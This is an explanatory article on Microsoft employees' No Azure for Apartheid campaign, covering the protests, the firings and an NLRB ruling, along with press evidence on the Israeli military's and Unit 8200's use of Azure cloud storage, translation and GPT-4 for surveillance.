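# No Azure for Apartheid: Microsoft employees' protests over the Israeli military's use of Azure and AI

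## What is No Azure for Apartheid, and what does it object to?

No Azure for Apartheid is a campaign of current and former Microsoft employees who want the company to stop selling cloud computing and artificial intelligence to the Israeli military and government. It began in 2024, during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, and "apartheid" is the campaign's term for Israel's treatment of Palestinians. Its members also call the war a genocide and say Microsoft is complicit in it. Israel rejects the charges of apartheid and genocide.

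Azure customers pay Microsoft to store their data and run their programs in its data centres instead of buying and housing their own servers, and they can take more capacity whenever they need it. *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers* (Grim and Ahmed, 2025) describes storage and processing power as the historical core of the platform. Microsoft later added the language models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in which it had invested billions of dollars.

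An army can buy the same services as any other large customer, and they work well together for intelligence work. Storage holds recordings and databases, and processing power is used to search them. Speech-to-text software transcribes recorded calls, translation software turns the Arabic into Hebrew, and a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can analyse the resulting text. Microsoft also sells its engineers' time by the hour to help customers build and maintain their systems.

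The customer in this dispute is the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD). Grim and Ahmed call it an umbrella customer, meaning that the ministry oversees the relationship with Microsoft while individual military units sign their own contracts and pay from their own budgets. Unit 8200, the buyer that later drew the most attention, is the military's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts communications and breaks codes much as the National Security Agency does for the United States.

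### Origins, demands and size

Microsoft employees' protest over Gaza at first had little to do with contracts. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition asking the company's leaders to call publicly for a ceasefire. Hossam Nasr, a software engineer, and Abdo Mohamed, a data scientist, spent months trying to reach executives through internal petitions and a staff group, Palestinians and Allies at Microsoft. In an interview for The New Arab's *Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide* (2025), Nasr said that the company's failure to respond led a handful of employees to look at what Microsoft sold and to whom, and to put pressure on executives instead of appealing to their consciences.

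The organisers formally launched the campaign in May 2024, after some research into Microsoft's Israeli business. The New Arab dates the start to late 2023, which may refer to the earlier organising. According to Common Dreams, the campaign's petition circulated inside Microsoft in May 2024, timed for the 76th anniversary of the Nakba, the Arabic name for the displacement of Palestinians when Israel was created. Nasr and Mohamed continued to speak for the campaign after Microsoft dismissed them in October 2024.

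The public version of the petition, Action Network's *Microsoft*, contains four demands:

1. Microsoft should end all Azure contracts and partnerships with the Israeli military and government. The petition's heading for this is "IOF off Azure", where IOF stands for "Israeli Occupation Forces", the campaign's name for the army.
2. It should disclose all its ties to the Israeli state, military and technology industry, weapons manufacturers included, and submit them to an independent audit. The yardsticks for the audit include Microsoft's own human rights statement and the Geneva Conventions.
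3. It should endorse an immediate and permanent ceasefire, as the earlier petition had asked.
4. It should protect Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees and their allies, along with pro-Palestinian speech and fundraising on company platforms.

After the October dismissals the organisers added that Microsoft should rehire the two men, apologise to them and investigate its human resources department.

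The petition's demand about contracts would end sales to the civilian parts of the Israeli government as well as to its military. The organisers usually give the press a narrower version. In *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI* (Biesecker, 2025), for example, Mohamed asked for "dropping contracts with the Israeli military".

Part of the objection concerns Microsoft's employees. Nasr told Arria (2025), in *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity*, that even arms manufacturers let their staff choose whether to work on military products, while people at Microsoft may not know that they are doing so. He said colleagues abroad had handled support requests that the Israeli military submitted under false names, though the evidence for this is the campaign's own account. In the same interview, Mohamed cited precedents: Microsoft left apartheid South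 Africa in 1986, acted to end sales to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and gave up an investment of nearly $70 million in an Israeli surveillance start-up.

The only figures for the campaign's size come from its organisers. In October 2025 they told Alvarez (*How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military*, 2025) that over 2,100 people had signed the internal petition, over 11,000 had signed the public one, and more than 200 employees had pledged to refuse support requests from the Israeli military. The number of active members is probably far smaller than the number of signatures. Much of the internal support came after a protest on 4 April 2025. Nasr said that spring that internal signatures had doubled in the weeks after the protest, which would put the earlier total at roughly 1,000 at most. The campaign did not speak for the whole workforce. Biesecker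 reports that some employees had spoken out in support of Israel and said that pro-Palestinian colleagues made them feel unsafe.

### The evidence before August 2025

Microsoft had disclosed almost nothing about its military business in Israel. Nasr told Arria that everything the campaign knew about the contracts came from leaks and press investigations.

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call produced the earliest of the main investigations. *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression* (Abraham, 2024) starts from a recording of a lecture that Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, head of the army's central computing unit, gave near Tel Aviv in July 2024. Dembinsky said that the ground invasion of October 2023 had overloaded the army's own servers, so the army had gone "outside, to the civilian world". The slides showed the logos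 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure. The article also draws on interviews with seven Israeli intelligence officials and with people in the defence ministry, the arms industry and the cloud companies, most of them unnamed.

Those sources spoke mostly about Amazon. They said that the Military Intelligence Directorate kept a store of surveillance data about Gaza's population on Amazon's cloud, and that on rare occasions the data had helped to confirm airstrikes. Azure had been the defence ministry's main cloud for years, but one source said that Amazon had underbid Microsoft for the surveillance store. The report contained no figures for Azure. Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, which republishes the full text, includes the army's reply that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the companies'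 public ones.

Amazon and Google have supplied the Israeli government with cloud services since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Microsoft bid for and lost. Israeli officials have said that Nimbus forbids the two companies from refusing service to particular government bodies, including the military. Microsoft sells to the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD) and its units under separate contracts and applies its own terms of service to them. It cited those terms when it disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

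Far more detail about the Israeli military's use of Azure came out in January 2025. Drop Site News, an American investigative outlet, obtained internal documents about the ministry's contracts with Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary and shared them with +972, Local Call and the Guardian. As commercial records, they were strong evidence of who had bought what. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, dozens of units in the air, ground and naval forces had bought Azure services, as had Unit 8200. The customers included Ofek, the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets, and the Military Advocate General's Corps, which handles prosecutions. "Rolling Stone", a system for managing the Palestinian population registry, also ran on Azure.

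Between October 2023 and June 2024, Israel's defense ministry paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support, or a little over $500 an hour. Drop Site found that another $30 million of such work was under consideration in 2024, but it could not establish the total value of the ministry's business with Microsoft. The Israeli army began buying access to GPT-4 through Azure in August 2023, two months before the war. During the war's first year, translation made up about half of the army's average monthly use of AI services, and GPT-4 about a quarter.

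The Associated Press published its investigation, *Concern grows as Israel uses US-made AI models during war*, on 18 February 2025. Its reporters had seen internal company data and a document setting out the terms of a $133 million contract between Microsoft and the ministry. They also interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, most of whom spoke anonymously. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), a second version of the same investigation, gives more detail on how intelligence officers worked with the software.

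The usage figures from the January and February reports often appear side by side, though they measure different things:

| Report | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine | 7 times, then 64 times | Monthly consumption of Azure AI services in October 2023 and in March 2024, against the month before the war |
| +972 Magazine | 20 times | Consumption of GPT-4 since October 2023, against the pre-war period |
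| Mednick and colleagues | nearly 200 times | Use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024, against the level before the attack |
| +972 Magazine | 60% | Rise in average monthly use of Azure storage in the first six months of the war, against the four months before it |
| Grim and Ahmed | over 155% | Growth in Azure storage from June 2023 to April 2024 |
| Mednick and colleagues | over 13.6 petabytes | All the data the military held on Microsoft servers in July 2024 |

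One investigation put use in March 2024 at 64 times the pre-war level, and the other put it at nearly 200 times. They used different baselines and may have counted different services, which could explain the gap. Both multiples show that demand rose steeply once the war began, but neither report gives the starting quantity, and use of a service that an army has barely begun to use can grow 200-fold and still be small. The storage figure of 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) is about 350 times the space needed for every book in the Library of Congress, but it covers everything the military kept with Microsoft, regardless of what it was.

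### Purchases, intelligence work and strikes

The campaign tends to merge these findings. Nasr told Arria that Microsoft stored 13.6 petabytes of "mass surveillance data", translated it and fed it into systems that decide who lives and who dies, but the Associated Press had reported 13.6 petabytes of military data of all kinds. He also said that Azure ran the military's target bank, while +972 had reported that the unit in charge of the target bank was an Azure customer. In early 2025, the strength of the evidence varied greatly across three separate claims: that the military bought Microsoft's services, that it used them in intelligence work, and that they contributed to particular strikes.

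The leaked records documented the purchases, the Associated Press separately saw company data, and Microsoft confirmed the relationship in May 2025. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft confirms it provides cloud artificial services to Israeli defence ministry*, the company said it supplied software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI services, including translation.

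The evidence that Israeli units used Microsoft's tools for intelligence work was good, but it came more from testimony than from documents. The leaked records do not show what the units did with the tools. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. +972 Magazine took this as a sign of combat or intelligence use, but it is suggestive at most, since the documents did not show whether GPT-4 ran on such systems. The testimony was more direct. Two sources in Unit 8200 told +972 that military intelligence had bought Azure storage and AI services for gathering intelligence, and an officer described working with Azure staff before the war on a system for monitoring Palestinians.

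Another officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages. He said he could then search the text for terms and patterns, for instance to find people giving each other directions, and check the results against the army's own targeting systems to pinpoint a location. All these witnesses were anonymous, but they spoke to two separate news organisations and their accounts agree. The amount of intercepted material held on Azure became public only in August 2025, with the reporting on stored phone calls.

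The officer's account also links Azure to targeting, since what he found there could pass into the systems that helped choose targets. Biesecker, writing a week after the investigation, summarised it in stronger terms, as proof that Microsoft and OpenAI models had been part of a military programme to select bombing targets. This is a fair reading of the testimony about targeting in general, but tracing a particular strike to a Microsoft product is much harder, and nobody had done it. The strikes in the August 2024 report involved Amazon's cloud. Grim and Ahmed noted that the companies behind Lavender, a program the army had used to identify targets, were unknown. One officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew, without naming the software. The Israeli military said that analysts and senior officers examine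 each target independently, and that AI tools make intelligence more accurate. According to Fortune, Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to target or harm people in Gaza.

The one strike that the Associated Press examined closely was an Israeli strike in November 2023 that hit a car in southern Lebanon and killed three girls and their grandmother. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed that it was a mistake. An intelligence officer said that AI had helped to pinpoint every target of the previous three years, but that people would have made the decision to fire. The officer said the error could have entered at any stage, from old information about a house to a mix-up between two vehicles. The account does not identify the software involved as Microsoft's.

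## What did the protesters do, and how did Microsoft treat them?

On Thursday 24 October 2024, at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, employees Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed held a lunchtime vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft dismissed them both by phone that night because of the vigil. Over the next ten months, members of the campaign interrupted executives on stage, camped at the headquarters and occupied an office, and Microsoft dismissed at least six more employees.

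### The first dismissals

*Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the vigil. It is a memo on whether the dismissals were legal, written by lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law in private companies. The agency blacked out the names, but the details match the case of Nasr and Mohamed. A calendar invitation asked all employees to join a walkout, vigil, speaker series and fundraiser, and publicity also ran on social media. Microsoft's security staff told the organisers they could not use company property, because they had advertised to outsiders, the company had not authorised the event and an outside organisation was sponsoring it. Security suggested public land nearby. The organisers went ahead on the campus with amplified sound and a large crowd, though the memo does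 not give its size. Microsoft dismissed the two employees for violating company policy and disregarding security's instructions.

Microsoft said much less in public. *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes its statement that it had "ended the employment of some individuals in accordance with internal policy". Nasr and Mohamed compared the vigil to the charity drives Microsoft allows its staff to hold. Nasr also said they had wanted to draw attention to what he called the company's complicity in genocide, so the event was a protest as well as a memorial. Mohamed, an Egyptian on a work visa, had about two months to find another employer or face deportation.

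Nasr said that Stop Antisemitism, a watchdog group, had announced his dismissal on social media more than an hour before Microsoft called him. Months earlier, the group had urged Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to act against him over his public statements on Israel. If Nasr is right about the timing, someone probably leaked the decision, but that does not show that the group influenced it.

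The next protest was a silent one on Monday 24 February 2025, six days after the Associated Press published its investigation. While Nadella was presenting new products at a staff meeting in Redmond, five employees standing about 15 feet away revealed T-shirts that together spelled out "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?" Nadella kept talking without acknowledging them, and two men ushered them out of the room. Microsoft did not answer when Biesecker asked whether it would discipline the employees.

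In March, after a rally outside an event in Seattle, members of the campaign went inside and shouted down Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive, according to Arria.

### The anniversary protests of 4 April 2025

Microsoft celebrated its 50th anniversary in Redmond on Friday 4 April, with co-founder Bill Gates among the guests. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was presenting new features on a live stream when Ibtihal Aboussad, a Toronto-based software engineer in the company's AI division, walked towards the stage. She shouted that Suleyman claimed to care about using AI for good while Microsoft "sells AI weapons to the Israeli military" (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest*). She said that 50,000 people had died and that Microsoft "powers this genocide in our region".

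Suleyman paused and replied, "Thank you for your protest, I hear you." Aboussad called him a war profiteer and told him that he and all of Microsoft had blood on their hands. She threw a keffiyeh, a scarf that has become a symbol of support for Palestinians, onto the stage. Security staff then led her out.

Later that day Vaniya Agrawal, another software engineer, interrupted a conversation between Gates, Ballmer and Nadella. According to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Microsoft Worker Fired for Israel Protest*, she called them hypocrites, demanded that they "cut ties with Israel" and shouted that 50,000 Palestinians in Gaza "have been murdered with Microsoft technology". Guards repeatedly thanked her while steering her to the door.

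Agrawal's claim went far beyond the evidence. Fifty thousand was roughly the number of Palestinians killed in the whole war up to then, and nobody had traced any of those deaths to a Microsoft product. Aboussad's phrase "AI weapons" was looser and had some basis in the Associated Press's reporting on target selection, but Microsoft sold general-purpose software and computing.

Both women then emailed colleagues. Aboussad wrote to Suleyman, Nadella and other executives that she had seen "no other moral choice" after learning that her part of the company was, in her words, powering the genocide of her people. She accused Microsoft of suppressing dissent and linked to the campaign's petition. Agrawal called Microsoft a "digital weapons manufacturer" and wrote that by working there "we are all complicit". NBC San Diego's *Microsoft terminates jobs of engineers who protested use of AI products*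 (2025) quotes both emails. Agrawal told Democracy Now! that the messages had reached thousands of employees and that other members of the campaign had helped plan the day.

Microsoft dismissed Aboussad on Monday 7 April during a call with human resources. The formal ground was "just cause, wilful misconduct, disobedience or wilful neglect of duty". In its letter, the company said she could have raised her concerns confidentially with her manager or with Global Employee Relations, its department for staff complaints. It accused her of seeking notoriety and "maximum disruption", and treated her email to the executives as an admission that she had acted deliberately. The company also faulted her for not apologising, according to Endicott (2025) in *Microsoft 50th anniversary protesters fired*, which draws on The Verge's reporting.

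O'Brien and Endicott both report that Agrawal had given two weeks' notice before the protest. Her last day was to be 11 April, so she had probably resigned around 28 March. Some of the confusion about her case arises because she announced her resignation to colleagues after interrupting the executives, in an email that Business Today's *'Farewell and free Palestine'* (2025) describes. On 7 April a manager wrote to her that Microsoft had "decided to make your resignation immediately effective today".

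The Jerusalem Post's *Anti-Israel Microsoft employee fired after disrupting Microsoft anniversary event* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson said one woman was dismissed and the other resigned, while the campaign said the company had terminated both. Microsoft's account is more accurate about how Agrawal's job ended, but it omits that the company cut short her final week.

### Build and the email filter

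On Monday 19 May 2025, a software engineer named Joe Lopez began shouting at Nadella in the opening minutes of Nadella's speech at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers, at the Seattle Convention Center. Security escorted Lopez out. In a mass email to colleagues, he disputed what the company had said about the use of Azure in Gaza. Protesters disrupted at least three executives' talks that week and gathered outside the venue, and Microsoft briefly cut the sound of one live stream, according to Fortune's *Microsoft fires worker who protested company's deal with Israeli military* (2025). Microsoft dismissed Lopez. The campaign said he had received a termination letter after the protest but could not open it.

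After protesters interrupted a talk by Neta Haiby, Microsoft's head of security for AI, she accidentally shared a screen of internal messages about Walmart's plans to use Microsoft's AI tools. *Microsoft is reducing 'politically focused emails'* (Nolan, 2025) describes the incident and the email restrictions that employees discovered the same week.

Employees found that Microsoft was blocking internal emails containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" and "genocide". The campaign made this public and called it part of a culture of "intimidation, retaliation, repression, and censorship". Microsoft confirmed that it had acted to reduce "politically focused emails". It said people had sent several messages to tens of thousands of employees within a couple of days, and it wanted such messages to reach only those who had signed up for discussion of these issues.

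The volume of email was a reasonable ground for Microsoft to limit mass mailings, but it does not explain why the company would filter messages by the words in them. Microsoft could have stopped unsolicited bulk email on any subject by limiting the number of recipients. A word filter singles out one subject and, unless it applies only to bulk email, can also block a private message between two colleagues about relatives in Gaza.

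### The encampment and the sit-in

The largest confrontation came in August 2025, after newspapers reported that Azure held recordings of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Around 20 August, current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment on the east side of the Redmond campus. Nasr said the protesters escalated because Microsoft had not responded adequately, according to a press extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA protest at Microsoft HQ targets alleged ties to Israeli military operations*. He also said the Israeli military's killing of Al Jazeera journalist Anas al-Sharif earlier that month had moved him to speak out more strongly.

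Protesters also kayaked in front of executives' waterfront homes and staged a sit-in at Brad Smith's office. In KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), which looks back on these events, Nasr said that police had arrested him at two of the August protests.

On Wednesday 27 August, Microsoft dismissed two employees who had joined the sit-in, citing "serious breaches of company policies and our code of conduct", according to TechCentral's *'No Azure for Apartheid' sparks tensions inside Microsoft* (2025). It then dismissed two more, Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, for their part in the recent protests, according to Kastrenakes's *Microsoft fires two more employees for participating in Palestine protests on campus*. The four dismissals brought the known total since October 2024 to eight, not counting Agrawal. Google had dismissed more than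 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus.

### Protests in 2026

The campaign returned to Build on 2 and 3 June 2026. The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026), which reads like a press release from the organisers, describes protests and disruptions "on land, sea, and air" and calls this the third year in a row. The first would have been in May 2024, within days of the campaign's launch.

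Later that month, a technician at a Microsoft data centre near Milan left the company in protest. Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft* identifies him only as Nour, because he feared for his safety. For nearly two years he had helped keep the site's power, cooling and security systems running. He gave a few weeks' notice and worked as usual until his last day, 26 June, when he sent thousands of colleagues an email with the subject line "Shut down the mass surveillance centres". The campaign helped him, and he told Domani that seeing other Microsoft workers speak out had given him the strength to do the same.

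Nour used "mass surveillance centres" to describe Microsoft's European data centres in general. The label is exaggerated, since such buildings serve many customers, but his message showed that the campaign had support beyond the engineers and office staff who had led the earlier protests. Microsoft could do little to discipline Nour because he had already resigned.

### Channels, disruption and retaliation

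After both the February and April 2025 protests, Microsoft said that it provided "many avenues for all voices to be heard", that employees should not disrupt its business, and that it asked those who did to move elsewhere.

The organisers said they had tried those avenues. Mohamed told Arria that questions about the Israeli contracts disappeared from internal forums, threads were closed and executives ignored the subject in Q&A sessions. Nasr said one member had called a company number for reporting human rights violations connected to its technology, but reached voicemail and could not file a complaint.

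These are the organisers' recollections, and other evidence supports them only in part. The Associated Press saw screenshots of a forum for raising concerns with senior leaders, in which more than a dozen employees asked whether Microsoft was breaking its own principles. The employee who filed the complaint had helped launch the campaign and circulated its petition, and the NLRB's lawyers found that Microsoft had taken no action over either. This employee had also written regularly to senior leaders and colleagues about the war since 2023, and Microsoft had disciplined them only for two comments that the lawyers describe as offensive.

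Employees could therefore object, at least some of the time, but they were unlikely to change anything. A line manager has no say over a contract with a defence ministry, and a confidential talk with human resources would not have told other employees what their work was for. In June 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (Adelson, 2026) reported that Microsoft had since decided to add internal reporting channels, which suggests that the campaign's criticism of the old ones had some merit.

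It is harder to argue that Microsoft retaliated against people for their opinions, because every known dismissal followed a protest on company premises or at a company event. But Microsoft's rule against disrupting business fits some cases better than others. Aboussad and Lopez interrupted executives' speeches at two of its biggest events of the year. The vigil took place at lunchtime and interrupted no speech or meeting, so Microsoft's case against Nasr and Mohamed is that they used the campus without permission and refused to move. Firing them the same day was a severe penalty for that, particularly for an employee whose right to stay in the country depended on his job.

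Agrawal defended disruption by arguing that Microsoft should not be able to celebrate while it was, in her view, taking part in a genocide. Disruption also won attention that petitions had not. After Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, Nasr told KIRO 7 that the decision was "validation that direct action works".

The protests also caused problems for people who had no part in the decision. Walmart's plans accidentally became public, and protesters interrupted talks that developers had come to Build to hear. Some employees also risked more than others by protesting. Agrawal, who was leaving anyway, acknowledged that she was in a privileged position and that many colleagues could not protest openly without endangering their jobs, families or homes.

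Some colleagues who supported Israel complained that pro-Palestinian staff made them feel unsafe. Biesecker gives no numbers and describes no incidents, so it is unclear whether they meant the protests, the messages on internal forums or something else. The campaign raised a similar concern in its petition, which asked Microsoft to protect Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. Microsoft owed both groups a workplace free of harassment, so it had reason to police threats and abuse, but colleagues' discomfort with a political view is a weaker reason to restrict it.

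### The labour-board case

On 22 April 2025 an individual filed a charge with the NLRB over the vigil dismissals (NLRB docket, *Microsoft Corporation*, 2025). American law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", which broadly means improving their pay, conditions or position as employees. It does not protect political speech at work as such. The case therefore depended on whether the vigil was at least partly about the employees' own working lives.

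The NLRB's lawyers concluded on 10 July 2026 that it had not. In their view, the vigil aimed to make Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli government, to raise awareness of Gaza and to raise money for humanitarian relief. The Board's 2024 Home Depot decision posed a difficulty for this view, because under it a protest keeps its protection if working conditions are one of its objectives, even a minor one. In that case an employee refused to remove a Black Lives Matter message from a work apron, and the Board held that the refusal grew out of complaints about racism in the same workplace, as Labor Relations Update's *When is a protest in the workplace not a workplace protest* (2026) explains.

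The campaign's petition included a demand about employees' safety and speech. But the invitation to the vigil linked only to a set of campaign materials, which linked to the months-old petition. The lawyers found this connection too indirect to make working conditions an objective of the vigil.

The lawyers also rejected the argument of the employee who filed the charge that the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, which could hurt its finances and so reduce what its staff earned. They thought this connection was too indirect, and cited earlier decisions that the law does not protect efforts to change how a business is run, even if those efforts might affect its finances. They also found too little evidence that Microsoft's stated reasons were a pretext. They told the regional office in Seattle to dismiss the charge unless the employee withdrew it.

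Sean Redmond of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, welcomed the memo. Redmond (2026) argues that it draws a more predictable line between workplace advocacy and political activism, and that employers need not accommodate every political protest on their property just because employees are taking part. Decker (2026) notes, however, that such a memo is not binding, though it indicates how the agency's General Counsel will approach similar cases. Hugh Murray, an employment lawyer whose comments appear in McCarter's *New NLRB memo shows limited labor protections for political protest*, thought a board under a different administration could reach the opposite conclusion.

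The memo concerns only the vigil, but its reasoning would probably also count against Lopez and the four employees dismissed in August 2025, since they were protesting about contracts too. Aboussad worked in Canada, so American labour law may not cover her case.

A second NLRB docket, also headed *Microsoft Corporation* (2025), records a charge that another individual filed on 6 May 2025, alleging retaliation and coercive workplace rules. The case is listed as open, and nothing in the docket ties it to the protests. The docket lists Crystal Carey, then at the law firm Morgan Lewis, as one of Microsoft's lawyers. Carey has since become the NLRB's General Counsel, whose office produced the memo on the vigil. Her name is not on the vigil case's docket, and the published memo does not show whether she had any part in it.

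## What did the August 2025 investigation report about Unit 8200's data on Azure?

On 6 August 2025, two weeks before the encampment in Redmond, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by millions of Palestinians. The joint investigation draws on interviews with 11 anonymous sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The documents cover Microsoft's dealings with the unit and the amount of military data on the company's servers. The reporters relied mainly on the interviews for what the data contained and what officers did with it.

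### From suspects to a whole population

The idea came from Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021 to 2024. In 2015 he was an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command during a wave of stabbings by Palestinians, many of them teenagers unknown to the security services. He later wrote in a book about artificial intelligence that such an attacker may not know a day in advance that he will attack, which leaves traditional intelligence agencies helpless. An officer who served under him described his solution as "tracking everyone, all the time".

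At first, Unit 8200's own servers had room for the calls of only tens of thousands of people it had classed as suspects. The unit also had a system called "noisy message", which collected Palestinians' text messages and rated how dangerous each one seemed, but recorded speech takes up far more space than text. Intelligence sources said the unit could not "bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls" on its own infrastructure, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

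Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters in November 2021. According to the joint investigation, he won Nadella's support for a customised area of Azure, segregated from the parts that other customers use. Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* (2025) adds that the servers had extra layers of security at the unit's request. A dedicated team of Microsoft engineers then worked with Unit 8200 so the unit could use the cloud from its own bases. An internal document from early 2022 describes daily contact between the team and the unit. Some of the engineers had served in Unit 8200, which an intelligence source said made the work "much easier".

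The system began operating in 2022 and let officers play back and analyse stored calls, according to The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers*. The unit previously had space to store only suspects' calls, so officers had to choose a person before they could keep that person's conversations. The extra space let them store everyone's calls and go back to what people had said before anyone suspected them.

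Some people in the unit disliked the project. One source familiar with it said moving the data to Microsoft cost much more than buying servers and processors would have, and others were uneasy about keeping sensitive material abroad. Another source said Sariel used "cloud" and "Microsoft" as buzzwords to get a huge budget. Support grew after October 2023. An intelligence officer said the army expected to control Gaza for a long time, as it did the West Bank, and wanted the same surveillance in Gaza.

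### The legal warnings of 2022

The unit expected to initially store much of its raw intelligence in Microsoft data centres outside Israel. This worried Israel's justice and finance ministries, which warned that cloud providers could face lawsuits abroad and might then have to hand over data suspected of having been used to violate human rights.

A 2022 Justice Ministry legal opinion also warned that Israel could lose the service. France and Germany already required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The opinion said that if it came out that a provider was operating in the occupied territories, these laws could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. The unit went ahead anyway, with Sariel leading the project.

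The officials had identified the arrangement's weak point three years before the press did. Their warnings show what the Israeli government feared, but there is no sign that Microsoft saw them. Two advocacy groups have since used Dutch law to complain about other Israeli data. In December 2026 they asked the Dutch privacy regulator to investigate Microsoft over an Israeli government app that Palestinians use, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026).

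### How big was the archive?

The best-known figure, "a million calls an hour", was a target, and nobody has published a measured rate. +972 Magazine calls it the project's "ambitious goal", and the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist describes it as an unofficial mantra for what the unit wanted to collect. Globes inflated it to about a billion recordings an hour. A million an hour around the clock would be 24 million calls a day, or more than four for every resident of Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian wrote of "millions" of calls a day, which could be much less.

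The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. This is consistent with the 13,600 terabytes the Associated Press had reported for all the military's data on Microsoft servers a year earlier. Dozens of Israeli units used Azure, and the journalists could not tell how much of the Dutch total belonged to Unit 8200.

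The joint investigation compared the 11,500 terabytes to roughly 200 million hours of audio. A terabyte is a million megabytes, so the total is 11.5 billion megabytes, and dividing that by 200 million hours gives 57.5 megabytes an hour. At eight bits to the byte and 3,600 seconds to the hour, this is about 128 kilobits a second. That is the rate of uncompressed telephone sound (8,000 samples a second at 16 bits each), and it is also a common setting for compressed music files. Phone networks usually compress speech much more than this, and the number of hours depends heavily on how much:

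| Assumed recording quality | Megabytes per hour | Hours of audio in 11,500 terabytes | Hours of audio in 8,000 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 kilobits a second, uncompressed telephone sound | 57.6 | 200 million | 139 million |
| 64 kilobits a second, the standard for digital landlines | 28.8 | 400 million | 278 million |
| 12.2 kilobits a second, a common rate for mobile calls | 5.5 | 2.1 billion | 1.5 billion |

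The figure of 200 million hours therefore illustrates the scale of the data. It would measure recorded conversation only if all the data were audio at that one quality. But Common Dreams reported that Unit 8200 was storing 200 million hours of Palestinians' calls, which treats every unit's data as intercepted conversation.

In September 2025, the Guardian reported that the surveillance programme had held up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands before the unit hurriedly moved the data, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. This separate figure for the calls would be at most about 70% of the July total, and it is the better measure of the call archive's size.

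It also suggests that the unit recorded fewer calls than its target of a million an hour, compressed the audio or deleted older calls. If calls last two minutes on average, a million an hour would produce 800,000 hours of audio a day. Uncompressed, that would fill 8,000 terabytes in about six months, and the system had been running for about three years.

### What the unit used the calls for

Three Israeli intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 had used the archive to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza over the previous two years, and that it was often a basis for arrests and other military operations in the West Bank. Globes adds that the military monitored potential targets through conversations near them. The three sources' agreement is reasonable evidence that the archive played a part in planning strikes, but they identified no particular strike, so it is impossible to say how much the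 recordings contributed or who died as a result.

An intelligence officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". In the officer's account, the data on each person kept growing until almost nobody in the occupied territories was "clean". Recording everyone carries this risk because, over enough years of private conversation, most people will say something that sounds incriminating.

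The evidence for blackmail is weaker. +972 Magazine writes that the information "can be used" for blackmail, for detention without trial or to justify killings afterwards, but it does not say how many sources described blackmail. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) restated this as a claim that the military had done all three. More than a decade ago, long before the unit stored any data on Azure, former Unit 8200 soldiers said they had gathered details of civilians' debts, illnesses and sexual orientation that could be used to blackmail them. Their testimony makes blackmail with the new archive plausible but does not show that it happened.

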